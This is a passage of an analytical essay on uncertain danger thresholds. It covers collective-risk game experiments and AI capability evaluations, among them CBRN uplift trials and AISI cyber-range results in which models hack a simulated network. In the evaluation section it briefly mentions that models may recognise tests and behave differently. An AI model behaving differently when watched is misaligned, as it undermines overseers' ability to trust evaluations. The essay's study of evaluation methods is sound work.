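|---|---|
| 150 exactly, from the start | 64% |
| 100 to 200, from the start | 28% |
| 135 to 165, from round 6 | 28% |
| 145 to 155, from round 6 | 36% |

A precise warning at half-time therefore helped about as much as vague information at the start. The difference between 28% and 36% is only two groups out of 25.

Part of the problem was that five players paying the maximum of 4 tokens per round could add only 100 tokens in the last five rounds. Payments before the warning were consistent with the model's prediction of about 60 tokens, a reasonable amount for the danger players knew about at the time. A group with 60 tokens at half-time needed 90 of the remaining 100 to reach 150, so three skipped payments would put that total out of reach. It could not reach 165, the only safe total after the vaguer warning, even if every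 player paid the maximum. AI developers would face a similar limit if they had too little time left to build the safeguards they needed.

Knowing the threshold from the start did not always secure cooperation either. All 25 groups that knew the threshold was 100 tokens reached it, compared with 16 of the 25 that knew it was 150. Hurlstone and colleagues believe this is the first experimental evidence that knowing a threshold may not secure cooperation when reaching it is expensive. Players had less incentive to cooperate at the higher threshold. A player who paid a fair share of 150 tokens kept 10, only 6 more than if everyone had paid nothing, whereas a player who paid a fair share of 100 tokens kept 20. If making AI safe required developers to give up most of what they hope to gain, even a perfect warning might not secure cooperation.

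The warnings may still have been useful against a more distant danger. Hurlstone and colleagues loosely compare the 150-token threshold to a climate limit of 1.5°C and the 100-token threshold to 2°C, so a group that misses the first may still avoid the second. Of the groups that faced a range of 50 to 150 throughout, 80% gave at least 100 tokens. After the more precise warning, all 25 groups did, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.050). The paper reports 90% for the vaguer warning, which is impossible with 25 groups, but the result of its statistical test matches 24 of 25.

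### Whether 10% is the required precision

A rule of thumb from these experiments is that uncertainty must shrink to within about 10% of the true threshold before cooperation meaningfully improves, according to Lancaster University's *Uncertainty and cooperation in the fight against climate change*, a news item about the 2025 study. An early draft of the study, *Threshold uncertainty and early warning signals*, went further and called anything less precise "likely to be ineffective". The published version more cautiously suggests a figure between 30% and 10%, but the 2026 paper returns to "about 10%".

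The 10% does not always mean the same thing. Hurlstone and colleagues describe the 2014 range of 145 to 155 chips as 10% uncertainty because its full width, 10 chips, is 10% of the widest range in that experiment, which was 100 chips. Most readers would take 10% uncertainty to mean plus or minus 10%, as in $120 give or take $12, which is half the range's width divided by its midpoint. Measured that way, the 2014 range is plus or minus 3.3%. The two methods agree for the 2025 experiment because its widest range ran from zero to twice the midpoint.

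The table below puts all the uncertain ranges on both scales, from the most precise to the least.

| Experiment | Possible thresholds | Half-width divided by midpoint | Width as a share of the widest range | Groups that reached the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 145 to 155 | 3.3% | 10% | at least 4 of 10 |
| 2026, after warning | 145 to 155 | 3.3% | 10% | 9 of 25 |
| 2014 | 140 to 160 | 6.7% | 20% | 0 of 10 |
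| 2014 | 135 to 165 | 10% | 30% | 0 of 10 |
| 2026, after warning | 135 to 165 | 10% | 30% | 7 of 25 |
| 2025, after warning | 108 to 132 | 10% | 10% | 7 of 10 |
| 2025, after warning | 84 to 156 | 30% | 30% | 4 of 10 |
| 2014 | 100 to 200 | 33% | 100% | 0 of 10 |
| 2026 | 100 to 200 | 33% | 100% | 7 of 25 |
| 2026 | 50 to 150 | 50% | 100% | 20 of 25 |
| 2025 | 0 to 240 | 100% | 100% | 3 of 10 |

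The percentage of uncertainty alone is a poor predictor of whether people will cooperate. A range of plus or minus 10% did not help in 2014, when no group came near the midpoint, but it seems to have helped in 2025. In 2026 it raised payments, but no more groups reached the midpoint than when the range was 100 to 200 from the start. The best result in the table came from groups facing plus or minus 50%, whose midpoint required relatively low payments.

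Differences in how losses were calculated explain some of the difference between the 2014 and 2025 results. In 2014 the possible loss was €15 regardless of how much a player had already paid, so either all the expensive chips within the range were worth buying or none were. In 2025 players stood to lose 90% of whatever money they had left. The first dollars they paid therefore protected a larger sum than the last, and self-interest could lead a group to pay part of what was needed. Having only one round may also have made the 2014 players cooperate less.

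A warning that makes some thresholds more likely without ruling any out may do little good. In one version of Dannenberg and colleagues' 2011 game, players knew from the start that the threshold could be anything from €0 to €240, but that values near €120 were much more likely than the extremes. Even with this early information, only two of ten groups gave at least €120, the same number as when all the values were equally likely.

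AI capability has no agreed unit, so a target of 10% would be hard even to interpret. The chance that one more month of delay is decisive is a better guide.

### Pledges made after the warning

In the 2026 experiment, the pledges players made before round 1 were poor predictors of what their groups eventually gave. The pledges before round 6 were much better predictors, except after the warning of 145 to 155 tokens, when pledges and payments varied so little between groups that there was hardly anything to predict. Hurlstone and colleagues conclude that countries should submit new climate plans whenever a precise warning arrives.

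The 2011 experiment had a similar result for proposals. Groups with higher second proposals contributed significantly more, but higher first proposals made no significant difference once Dannenberg and colleagues controlled for other factors. By round 6, players had seen how much the others were willing to contribute, and they lowered their proposals to what looked feasible.

Another reason later pledges predict better is that a pledge covers all ten rounds, and five of them are over when players make the second one. If someone has already paid 12 tokens and pledges 24, only the other 12 are still uncertain. Even a pledge that revealed nothing about a player's intentions would therefore look fairly accurate. The paper compares second pledges with total payments, but comparing them with payments in the last five rounds alone would be a fairer test. Second pledges also predicted better in the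 groups that received no warning, so new information about the threshold can't be the main reason.

Predicting behaviour is also different from changing it. An experiment by Tavoni and colleagues, which Hurlstone and colleagues describe, provides some evidence that renewed pledges can change it. For the first three rounds, the computer made three players in each group pay the maximum while the other three paid nothing. The players who had kept their money went on paying much less, unless everyone could make pledges in rounds 4 and 7. Pledging greatly improved the groups' chances of success, because the richer players could promise to make up the difference and the poorer ones were willing to believe them.

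But those players knew their threshold. Nobody has tested whether renewed pledges make a warning about an uncertain threshold more effective, because every group that received a warning in the 2025 and 2026 experiments then made new pledges right away. If an AI developer renews its safety promises after a worrying test result, its rivals can learn most from the promises that go beyond what it already does.

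## Who gathers information about a threshold and what sharing it does

In Hurlstone and colleagues' experiments, the experimenters gave players the warnings for free, but in AI someone has to pay for the tests. A developer might prefer to wait for a rival to run a long laboratory trial and then read the results. If every developer waits, nobody runs the trial.

### What information is worth to one player

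Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues (2026), in *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, modelled this choice. A population of 100 players forms random groups of eight. Each player has €100 and can contribute €10 or nothing. The group needs a certain number of contributors, from zero to eight. If it has too few, each player loses the €100 with a known probability. Contributors lose their €10 either way. Players don't know how many contributors their group needs, but they can pay to find out before they decide.

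Two kinds of players buy information. Some contribute only if the group needs at least four contributors, and others contribute only if it needs fewer than four. Players who always contribute or never contribute don't buy it.

How much a player should pay for the information, if they could use it perfectly, depends on what they would gain by contributing at each threshold. A contribution changes the outcome only if the others leave the group exactly one contributor short. If this happens with probability *q* at a given threshold, and a group that falls short loses everything with probability *p*, the player gains an average of *p* × *q* × €100 − €10 by contributing.

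Suppose a player is sure that three of the other seven will contribute, and thinks that all nine possible thresholds are equally likely. The player's €10 is decisive only if the threshold is four. At a 90% risk, contributing gains €80 in that case and loses €10 at each of the other eight thresholds. These cancel out, so contributing without knowing the threshold gains nothing on average. An informed player contributes only when the threshold is four and gains an average of €80 / 9, or €8.89, so the information is worth €8.89.

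In general, let *G* be the average gain from the thresholds where contributing pays and *L* the average loss from the thresholds where it doesn't, with each average counting the other thresholds as zero. An informed player gets *G*, while an uninformed player gets the better of *G* − *L* from contributing and zero from holding back. Information is therefore worth the smaller of *G* and *L*. A player can lose at most the €10 they contribute, so *L* is never more than €10 and information is never worth more than a contribution costs. If *G* is very large, the player would have contributed anyway, and the information only saves them from wasting money.

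| Chance of losing everything after a miss | *G* | *L* | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €0 | €8.89 | €0 |
| 50% | €4.44 | €8.89 | €4.44 |
| 90% | €8.89 | €8.89 | €8.89 |
| 100% | €10.00 | €8.89 | €8.89 |

Information is worth less to a player who can't predict what the others will do. If each of the other seven tossed a coin to decide, the value of information at a 90% risk would fall from €8.89 to €4.31, because a player who knew the threshold still couldn't be sure of being decisive. The chance of being decisive would be highest, at about 27%, for thresholds of four and five.

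These figures exclude the purchase's effect on the other players. At a 50% risk, a selfish player would refuse to pay €5 for the information, but if they bought it and acted on it, the other seven players would gain €38.89 between them on average. A developer that pays for a good test is in a similar position, since most of the people the test might protect are not its shareholders.

### When information makes groups worse off

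Players in the model tend to copy others who earn more, and occasionally try something at random, rather than doing these calculations. When information costs €1, a tenth as much as contributing, 30% to 50% of the population ends up buying it, and groups reach the threshold more often at nearly every level of risk. When it costs €10, few players buy it, and groups do worse than if nobody could buy it. This is probably because a buyer who contributes has spent €20, so players see that some contributors earn very little and copy the players who give nothing.

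People who buy information don't end up richer, even when it is cheap. They always decide by whether the threshold is at least four, when they should consider whether their own €10 is likely to be decisive. As a result, even before subtracting the price of the information, they earn less than they would by always contributing or never contributing, whichever pays more. Their contributions still help others. Without informed members' contributions, up to 48% to 96% of successful groups would have failed, depending on which thresholds are likely.

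Information can also do harm when people use it as a reason to wait. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar model in which players know the threshold and pay to learn the probability of disaster. Groups were more successful when the population included players who contributed whenever this probability was at least 20%, and less successful when it included players who held out for 60% or 80%. With those more demanding players, raising the price of the information helped, because fewer of them bought it and used it to justify doing nothing. So a developer that pays for excellent tests but acts only on overwhelming evidence may be no safer for having run them.

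### One buyer informing the others

Fernández Domingos and colleagues then let buyers tell the rest of their group what they had learned. This brought in players who buy nothing, act on the information if someone else provides it, and otherwise don't contribute. Groups began to cooperate at lower levels of risk, because several players could coordinate their contributions using information that one of them had bought. The improvement was largest where high thresholds were likely, since groups facing a high threshold needed most of their members to act.

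Sharing also gives each player a reason to let someone else buy the information, because a second copy is worthless. Economists call this a volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone wants the job done but would rather someone else did it. At low risk, buyers earn less than the players who rely on them. At higher risk, buyers earn more, despite the cost, because players who wait to be told sometimes end up in a group where nobody has bought the information.

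In another version, each player had about seven neighbours in a network and could pass on what they heard. When messages travelled further, fewer players bought information, but groups succeeded at least as often.

Random errors in the messages did almost no harm. A player who hears "six" when the truth is "five" still contributes, and when errors do change decisions, some players contribute unnecessarily while others wrongly hold back. False sources did much more damage because they always reported a threshold of zero, so their errors all pushed people towards doing nothing. Five false sources among the 100 players lowered the success rate by 14 to 16 percentage points. When high thresholds were likely and a few players had many more connections than the rest, five false sources in the best-connected positions cut the success rate from 27% to 2%.

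These figures overstate the effect of the lies, because the false sources also never contributed. In one case, 20 false sources reduced success from 81% to 12%. When the same number of non-contributors said nothing, success still fell to 41%, so more than half of the damage came from their not contributing.

Buyers limited the spread of false reports because each buyer sent out a true report that competed with them. False reports reached 35% of players when fewer than 5% of players were buyers, but only 6% when more than 15% were. Cooperation recovered after the sources of false reports disappeared.

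For AI, this suggests worrying less about scattered mistakes than about errors that all make AI look safer than it is. A widely used test that fails to bring out what AI systems can do would produce such errors without anyone lying. The model is of little use for understanding false alarms, because its false sources never exaggerated the danger and its players never learned to distrust a source that had misled them. That loss of trust is probably the main harm false alarms do.

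### Paying for a signal, and being seen to pay

People seem willing to buy this kind of information. In *You Know, So I Know!* (Stangenberg and Xu, 2025), students in Groningen played in pairs, with a new partner in each of 12 rounds. Each had 10 units of money and could contribute 0, 5 or 10. The threshold was equally likely to be 10 or 20. If the pair reached it, each player received 15 units, and if not, they lost what they had contributed.

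Some players could pay 10 cents for a private signal that indicated the correct threshold 90% of the time. In a third version, players could buy the same kind of signal and see whether their partner had bought one, but not what the partner's signal was.

| | No signals available | Private purchase | Visible purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs that reached the threshold | 27% | 39% | 50% |
| Neither player bought | – | 24% | 19% |
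| One player bought | – | 30% | 29% |
| Both players bought | – | 54% | 69% |

Access to signals raised success by 12 percentage points, and making purchases visible added another 11. Nearly all the improvement came from pairs in which both players bought signals. Players who didn't buy any behaved much like those without access.

The best plan for two buyers is to contribute 5 after a signal of 10, and 10 after a signal of 20. Their signals agree 82% of the time, so if both follow this plan, they should succeed in 90.5% of rounds. But contributing 10 is a bad idea if the partner won't, and a player who can't see whether the partner bought has little reason to be confident that they will. Only 35% of buyers chose this plan when purchases were private, compared with 68% of those who saw that their partner had also bought. Buyers who saw that their partner hadn't bought contributed less than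 buyers in the private version.

Part of the 11-point gain came from a change in the mix of pairs. Both players bought in 54% of pairs when purchases were visible and in 40% when purchases were private, although individual players were not significantly more likely to buy. If success rates within each kind of pair had stayed the same, this change would have raised overall success by about 4 points. The remaining 7 points came from better cooperation between buyers.

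Stangenberg and Xu also ran versions in which they assigned players free signals in the same proportions. Private signals no longer raised contributions in these versions, but letting players see that their partner had a signal still helped. Perhaps people who buy information are those who intend to use it. If so, sending test results to a developer that never asked for them may change little.

A software fault in the experiment treated signals as perfectly accurate when carrying out some players' decisions. It affected about 6% of observations in those sessions, and the researchers corrected the payoffs and found no clear change in behaviour. A bigger reservation is that the experiment used pairs, which are the easiest groups to coordinate. Stangenberg and Xu mention a study by Deb and colleagues in which the chance to acquire information had negative effects. That study used groups of four,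 whose members faced unequal risks and updated their beliefs poorly.

### Private and common signals

In Stangenberg and Xu's experiment, partners never learned each other's signals. *Crossing the Point of No Return* (Fischbacher, Güth and Levati, 2011) compared private signals with common ones. In that experiment, 384 students in Jena played in groups of four, with 10 points each. Every player received a signal between 3 and 8, and the threshold was the sum of the group's four signals, so a group could reach it exactly if each member contributed the number they had been given. In some groups all four signals were the same and everyone knew this, so a player who saw a 5 knew the threshold was 20. In the others, the signals were drawn separately and players saw only their own.

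Common signals made groups more successful only when missing the threshold cost players half of their earnings. When it cost 9%, a selfish player did best by contributing nothing whatever the signal, and contributions fell sharply over the ten rounds with both common and private signals. At the higher cost, players followed a common signal exactly in 20% of choices and gave at least that much in 50%. With private signals, the figures were 7% and 33%.

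When signals were private, players often gave more than their signal if it was low and less if it was high. Fischbacher and colleagues had predicted this because they expected players to want to be fair. A player who draws an 8 suspects that the others have lower numbers and will give less, so giving 8 seems unfair. But when several players draw high numbers and reason this way, the group falls short. Developers could have a similar problem if each sees only its own worrying result and assumes that its rivals' results are less worrying.

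This is suggestive evidence for sharing, but the experiment can't separate the benefit of better information from the benefit of knowing that everyone else has it too. Players with common signals knew the threshold exactly, while those with private signals knew only their own part of it. Common signals also helped mainly when they were low. When the threshold was high, groups often missed it even though everyone knew where it was, as in Hurlstone and colleagues' later experiment.

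### Could more public information do harm?

The best-known argument against publishing information comes from Morris and Shin's *Social Value of Public Information* (2002). In their model, many people each want to choose an action that fits the true state of the world, such as the real value of a company. They also want their action to be close to other people's, like an investor trying to guess what other investors will buy. Each person sees a public report and has some private information, and both contain errors.

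People rely too heavily on the public report, because it tells them what others are likely to do as well as what is true. Any error in it then misleads everyone in the same direction. Let *s* be the weight people put on matching others, from 0 to 1, and let precision be one divided by the variance of the error. A slightly more precise public report lowers welfare only if *s* is above one half and

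private precision / public precision > 1 / ((2*s* − 1)(1 − *s*))

The right-hand side is smallest when *s* is 0.75, where it equals 8, so private information must be more than eight times as precise as the public report. Suppose *s* is 0.75, private information has a precision of 8, and the public report has a precision of 1. A person then gives the report a third of their attention, although its precision justifies only a ninth.

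| Precision of the public report | Average squared error in people's actions |
|---|---|
| No report | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0.085 |

A poor report is worse than none here, but a report half as precise as private information does no harm, and an equally precise one helps considerably. Svensson (2005), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, concluded that more public information is good except in very special circumstances. Morris, Shin and Tong called this an important contribution to the debate in a reply with the same title.

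Honest pooling of AI test results is unlikely to meet the condition on precision. If ten developers have independent and equally good estimates of where danger begins, the average is ten times as precise as a single estimate. If their tests share the same blind spots, the average may be hardly better than a single estimate, but it won't be eight times less precise. A vague official statement could be eight times less precise than what developers know privately, but at present they don't seem to know much about the danger threshold that they could withhold.

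The model's other main assumption, that matching others is a zero-sum contest, fits even less well. In that contest, one person's gain from guessing the crowd is another's loss, and the effort is useless to society. In a threshold game, matching others saves the group. Angeletos and Pavan (2005) show in *Efficiency and Welfare with Complementarities and Asymmetric Information* that when one person's investment makes other people's investments more productive, people coordinate too little and benefit from information that is more accurate or more widely shared. In markets that resemble Morris and Shin's contest, shared information can make people worse off.

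Threshold games resemble the investment case more closely, though neither model has a cliff edge. A player who expects the others to contribute more than enough has a reason to give less. Information about a rival's progress is also different, because a race between companies has a large zero-sum element.

Two of Morris and Shin's concerns still apply to shared tests. The first is that errors in separate tests partly cancel out, but an error in a test that everyone relies on does not. The second is that public information reduces the incentive to pay for private information, much as wider sharing reduced the number of buyers in Fernández Domingos and colleagues' networks. If developers stopped running their own tests because a shared one was available, nobody would be able to notice that the shared test was wrong.

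## How precisely capability evaluations can locate danger

A shared evaluation starts with an attack scenario and ends with a decision about a model. Testers have to make choices and guesses at every step in between, so the evaluation can go wrong at many points.

### One biological evaluation from start to finish

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon tested whether an unreleased model helped people plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The tests measured uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with public tools such as a search engine.

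In the biological test's scenario, a lone attacker had $7,500 and wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. The researchers chose the weapon, the target and the attacker's motive, so the result might not hold for another weapon or another kind of attacker. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that organised groups can pool skills and equipment that a lone attacker lacks, and that insiders can bypass checks altogether.

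The researchers then needed a task that people could do safely, so they chose writing a plan. The 139 participants in the biological test had each taken at least one relevant college course, but none had finished a degree in the field. Forty-nine wrote a plan with the model's help, and 90 used only a search engine. Half of the 90 came back on a second day to improve their plans with the model. Nobody carried out a plan, so experts had to guess whether the plans would work. The participants also decided what to ask the model, and more skilled users might have got more help from it.

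At least two scientists and two specialists in terrorism or security graded each plan, without knowing whether its author had used the model. They estimated the chance of success at each stage of the attack. The researchers called in another expert only if two estimates were at least 30 percentage points apart, yet they treated an average rise of 10 points as large enough to matter. Averaging over many plans removes most of the random disagreement between experts, but not a mistake they all make.

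The last step was to judge whether the scores meant danger. The model counted as giving "material uplift" if at least one score rose by 10% or more of its scale, the rise was statistically significant, and both conditions held for new plans as well as revised ones. Only the radiological plans met this rule. The rule is good for avoiding false alarms, but a real effect that is small, or that appears only in new plans, would not meet it. The finding of no material uplift in biology therefore doesn't mean that the model gave no help.

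A second criterion shows how much can depend on the cut-off. Experts judged whether the model taught as well as an experienced teacher with a PhD, and the model exceeded the criterion if it did so at least 10% of the time. Gupta and colleagues chose 10% after discussions with experts. In biology, the model taught that well 19% of the time, so it would have fallen below a 20% cut-off.

### People with and without a model

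Amazon's test was a human uplift study, which compares people working with a model to people working without one. Such studies are more informative if the participants do the physical work as well as the planning. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind. In the trial, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 trying to learn the main steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

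Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core steps, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other measures were slightly more favourable to the models. For example, 69% of participants with models grew cells, compared with 55% of the others (p = 0.059). In an analysis of all five tasks combined, which they added after seeing the results, the researchers estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times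 as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

The upper end of the laboratory trial's confidence interval is 11 times the lower end, compared with only 1.2 times for the range that made people pay more in Hurlstone and colleagues' 2025 experiment. If the true completion rate were 6.6% in both groups, narrowing the trial's interval to plus or minus 10% would take about 24,000 participants. Easier tasks would require fewer participants because more people would finish them, but they would also be less like what an attacker has to do.

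Tests on a computer are cheaper and suggest a much larger effect than the laboratory trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave written and programming tasks to 57 novices, 47 of whom had a science background. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices without them. The two studies measured different things, so their results don't conflict, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* advises against comparing such estimates directly.

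Some of the gap probably comes from a lack of hands-on skill. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Some of it also comes from how people used the models. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences to users who couldn't recognize the mistake, and four in ten users never uploaded a picture of their work. Either obstacle could shrink. *ABC-Bench* (2026) is a set of biology tasks on which leading models already match or beat experts. It includes a demonstration in which an older OpenAI model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA.

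A small trial that finds no clear difference between two models can't show that both are harmless. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus with help from either Beam, a new model, or Kimi K3, an existing one. The difference between the models was not statistically significant, and one participant's result was far from the rest. The report nevertheless concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift, and Beam's developer used the trial as one input in assessing the risk of releasing Beam.

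### Eight months of cyber tests

Hacking is easier to test, because a model can carry out the whole attack on a simulated network, known as a cyber range. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has studied more than 30 leading AI systems. Its April 2026 report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, described the first complete success on The Last Ones, a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network. AISI thinks the attack would take human experts 20 hours. No model had yet completed AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site.

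AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model had completed both by May. AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It published the results on December 1 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
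| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
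| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The Zero Energy cyber range follows many of the practices that security experts recommend, and its builders left no deliberate way in. AISI told the models only that they had to take control of the fictional company's research systems by recovering an administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

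GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

Some features of the test made the attack easier than a real one. Automated protection was running, but no person or AI was watching for intruders. One of Windows' security features was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. AISI had intended the models to break into the outer systems before reaching the protected ones, but a misconfigured router let them skip that step. The network was small and kept everything on its own machines, whereas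 most organisations use cloud services. OpenAI's models had their cyber safeguards switched off, which is the right choice for measuring ability but doesn't show what an ordinary user could get the models to do.

Other features of the tests may have hidden some of the models' ability. The models had no human help, and AISI thinks larger budgets or better supporting software could improve the results. Nobody can combine these errors into a single margin of error, because they go in opposite directions and AISI has not measured most of them.

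### What a score leaves open

A score on a fair test is best read as a minimum, because a model may be able to do things it failed to do in the test. When Claude Mythos Preview failed the Cooling Tower test in April, AISI could not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck on the ordinary computer network and never reached much of that equipment.

Elicitation, or drawing out a model's full ability, makes a large difference to evaluation results. In a separate set of shorter hacking tasks, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) to compare results over time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million. A tester who had stopped every run at 2.5 million would probably have recorded no successes and might have judged the model much less dangerous. Models may also recognise that they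 are being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use.

Evaluations can also mislead people when they test an early version of a model. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that some people thought Claude Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5 because they had looked at results for an early version of Mythos Preview. The version that selected organisations received was much stronger.

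Even a precisely measured score may not show how much more a model can do. If a model succeeds in 12 runs out of 12, its true success rate on that task is very likely above 78%. That is precise enough for most purposes, but it doesn't show how much harder the task could have been before the model started to fail. A test on which models score close to 100% is saturated, and it can no longer distinguish a model that just passes from one that could do far more. AISI's shorter tasks are now saturated. Without the limit on tokens, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task would have to be before they started to fail.

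Zero Energy may have given AISI no useful reading between failure and saturation. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, and the next model tested always did. But another test of these two models found a smaller change. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by a security company, reports these success rates on attacks against real software and hardware:

| Irregular's difficulty label | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
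|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

A developer who saw only AISI's result might think that hacking ability had gone from nothing to mastery, while one who saw only Irregular's might think it had roughly doubled or, on easy tasks, quadrupled. Combining the two gives a better picture, but Irregular's difficulty labels are not a reliable scale. GPT-5.6 Sol did no worse on hard challenges than on easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones.

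### Knowing the ability without knowing the danger

The December results leave little doubt that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a network like Zero Energy if nobody is watching. It is much less clear how much damage this ability would cause in the world, because that depends on how many attackers can get past OpenAI's safeguards, how well real organisations protect themselves, and whether defenders use similar models to fix their weaknesses first. Running the range another hundred times would not answer any of these questions.

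A better test might help only a little, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that the laboratory trial's results applied to real attackers, and that somewhere between 10 and 1,000 people a year (invented numbers) would try to make a biological weapon. The highest estimate of attempts is then 100 times the lowest. The highest estimate of the models' effect is 11 times the lowest, so the highest estimate of successful attacks is about 1,100 times the lowest. A perfect trial would remove the factor of 11 but leave the factor of 100. People would also still have to agree on how many successful attacks were too many.

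Uplift studies do, however, offer some evidence about the danger threshold, because they connect a model's knowledge to what a person can do with it. By mid-2025, models were beating experts on difficult virology questions, but the laboratory trial suggests that novices using models still mostly couldn't do an expert's work. So if danger to the public depends on what novices can do, it probably begins at a score above an expert's on such questions. The trial can't show how far above, and the threshold will change if robots do more of the laboratory work.

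### Can thresholds be precise?

Supporters of precise thresholds argue that results are hard to interpret without them. Gupta and colleagues want testers to choose their criteria before collecting data, because otherwise a company can look at the results and then decide what would have counted as dangerous. They also complain that studies differ so much in their participants, scenarios and scoring that nobody can compare them. Amazon used precise criteria to check the changes it made after the radiological result. It retrained the model and updated its content filter, then repeated the test and found that the model no longer exceeded the criteria.

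Other industries have gone further than AI in defining acceptable risk. US aviation rules set the acceptable chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing at one in a billion per hour of flight, according to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which covers a meeting of AI, aviation and nuclear experts. Some participants thought AI could follow this example, pointing out that the nuclear industry was also young when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

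The sceptics at the meeting replied that AI systems keep changing, have many uses and have caused few recorded accidents from which to estimate such odds. Participants also found it hard to translate a level of risk into a level of capability that a developer can test for. They warned that a number can hide a value judgement, since someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

The two sides are partly talking about different thresholds. Amazon's experience shows that a developer can make a capability threshold precise enough to test, retest and compare. The sceptics are right that this doesn't make the danger threshold any easier to find. Gupta and colleagues came closest to linking the two thresholds when they compared the experts' estimates of success with how often real attempts had led to attacks. That comparison gives the cut-off some historical basis, but the people who made those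 attempts had no AI to help them.

People may trust a precise number more than they should. The groups that Hurlstone and colleagues studied kept aiming for an obvious number, though it gave them only an even chance of safety. If every developer adopted Amazon's cut-offs, their models would be much easier to compare, but developers might also come to treat anything below the cut-offs as safe.

### Acting when a test cannot rule danger out

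Some developers no longer wait for a clear evaluation result before adding safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against biological misuse and theft of the model. The company had not established that the model was capable enough to need them, but could no longer rule this out. Two months later, OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, although it had no definite evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

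In August 2026, OpenAI applied this reasoning to hacking. It could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, so it stepped up testing of its safeguards and security to the standard suited to a model at that level. OpenAI reported that the released model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of prohibited requests in its tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also applied stricter limits to accounts that looked risky.

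A model can also reach the Critical level by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy tests something close to this. AISI said in December that its results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models were at the Critical level. OpenAI had begun to act more than three months before this outside evidence appeared. If it had waited for Zero Energy before acting, it would already have released both models.

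Under this approach, a company adds safeguards when its tests can no longer rule out danger, which may be well before the model is dangerous. The company doesn't have to know exactly where danger begins, and the approach is a sensible response to scores that show only the minimum a model can do. But the timing depends on which tests the company uses. Easy tests that every model passes bring safeguards early. Tests that fail to draw out a model's ability can delay safeguards, so companies that want to avoid the expense have a reason to prefer them.

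The statement "we cannot rule it out" also gives rivals only a vague warning. It means danger may already have begun or may still be far off, and it may soon be true of every leading model. Developers disagree about how much doubt should count. Anthropic responded to inconclusive evidence about biology by adding safeguards, whereas Beam's developer took an inconclusive trial as a sign that its model offered no material uplift.

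## Pooling test results among developers and governments

When several evaluators test for the same danger and all get uncertain answers, combining the answers should give a better one, because some of their mistakes will cancel out. How much this helps depends mainly on whether they make the same mistakes.

### What averaging can remove

Suppose *n* evaluators estimate the same quantity, and each has a typical error (a standard deviation) of *σ*. Let *ρ* be the correlation between any two evaluators' errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone always makes the same mistake. The variance of the sum of the errors is *nσ*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*ρσ*². Dividing by *n*² and taking the square root gives the typical error of the average:

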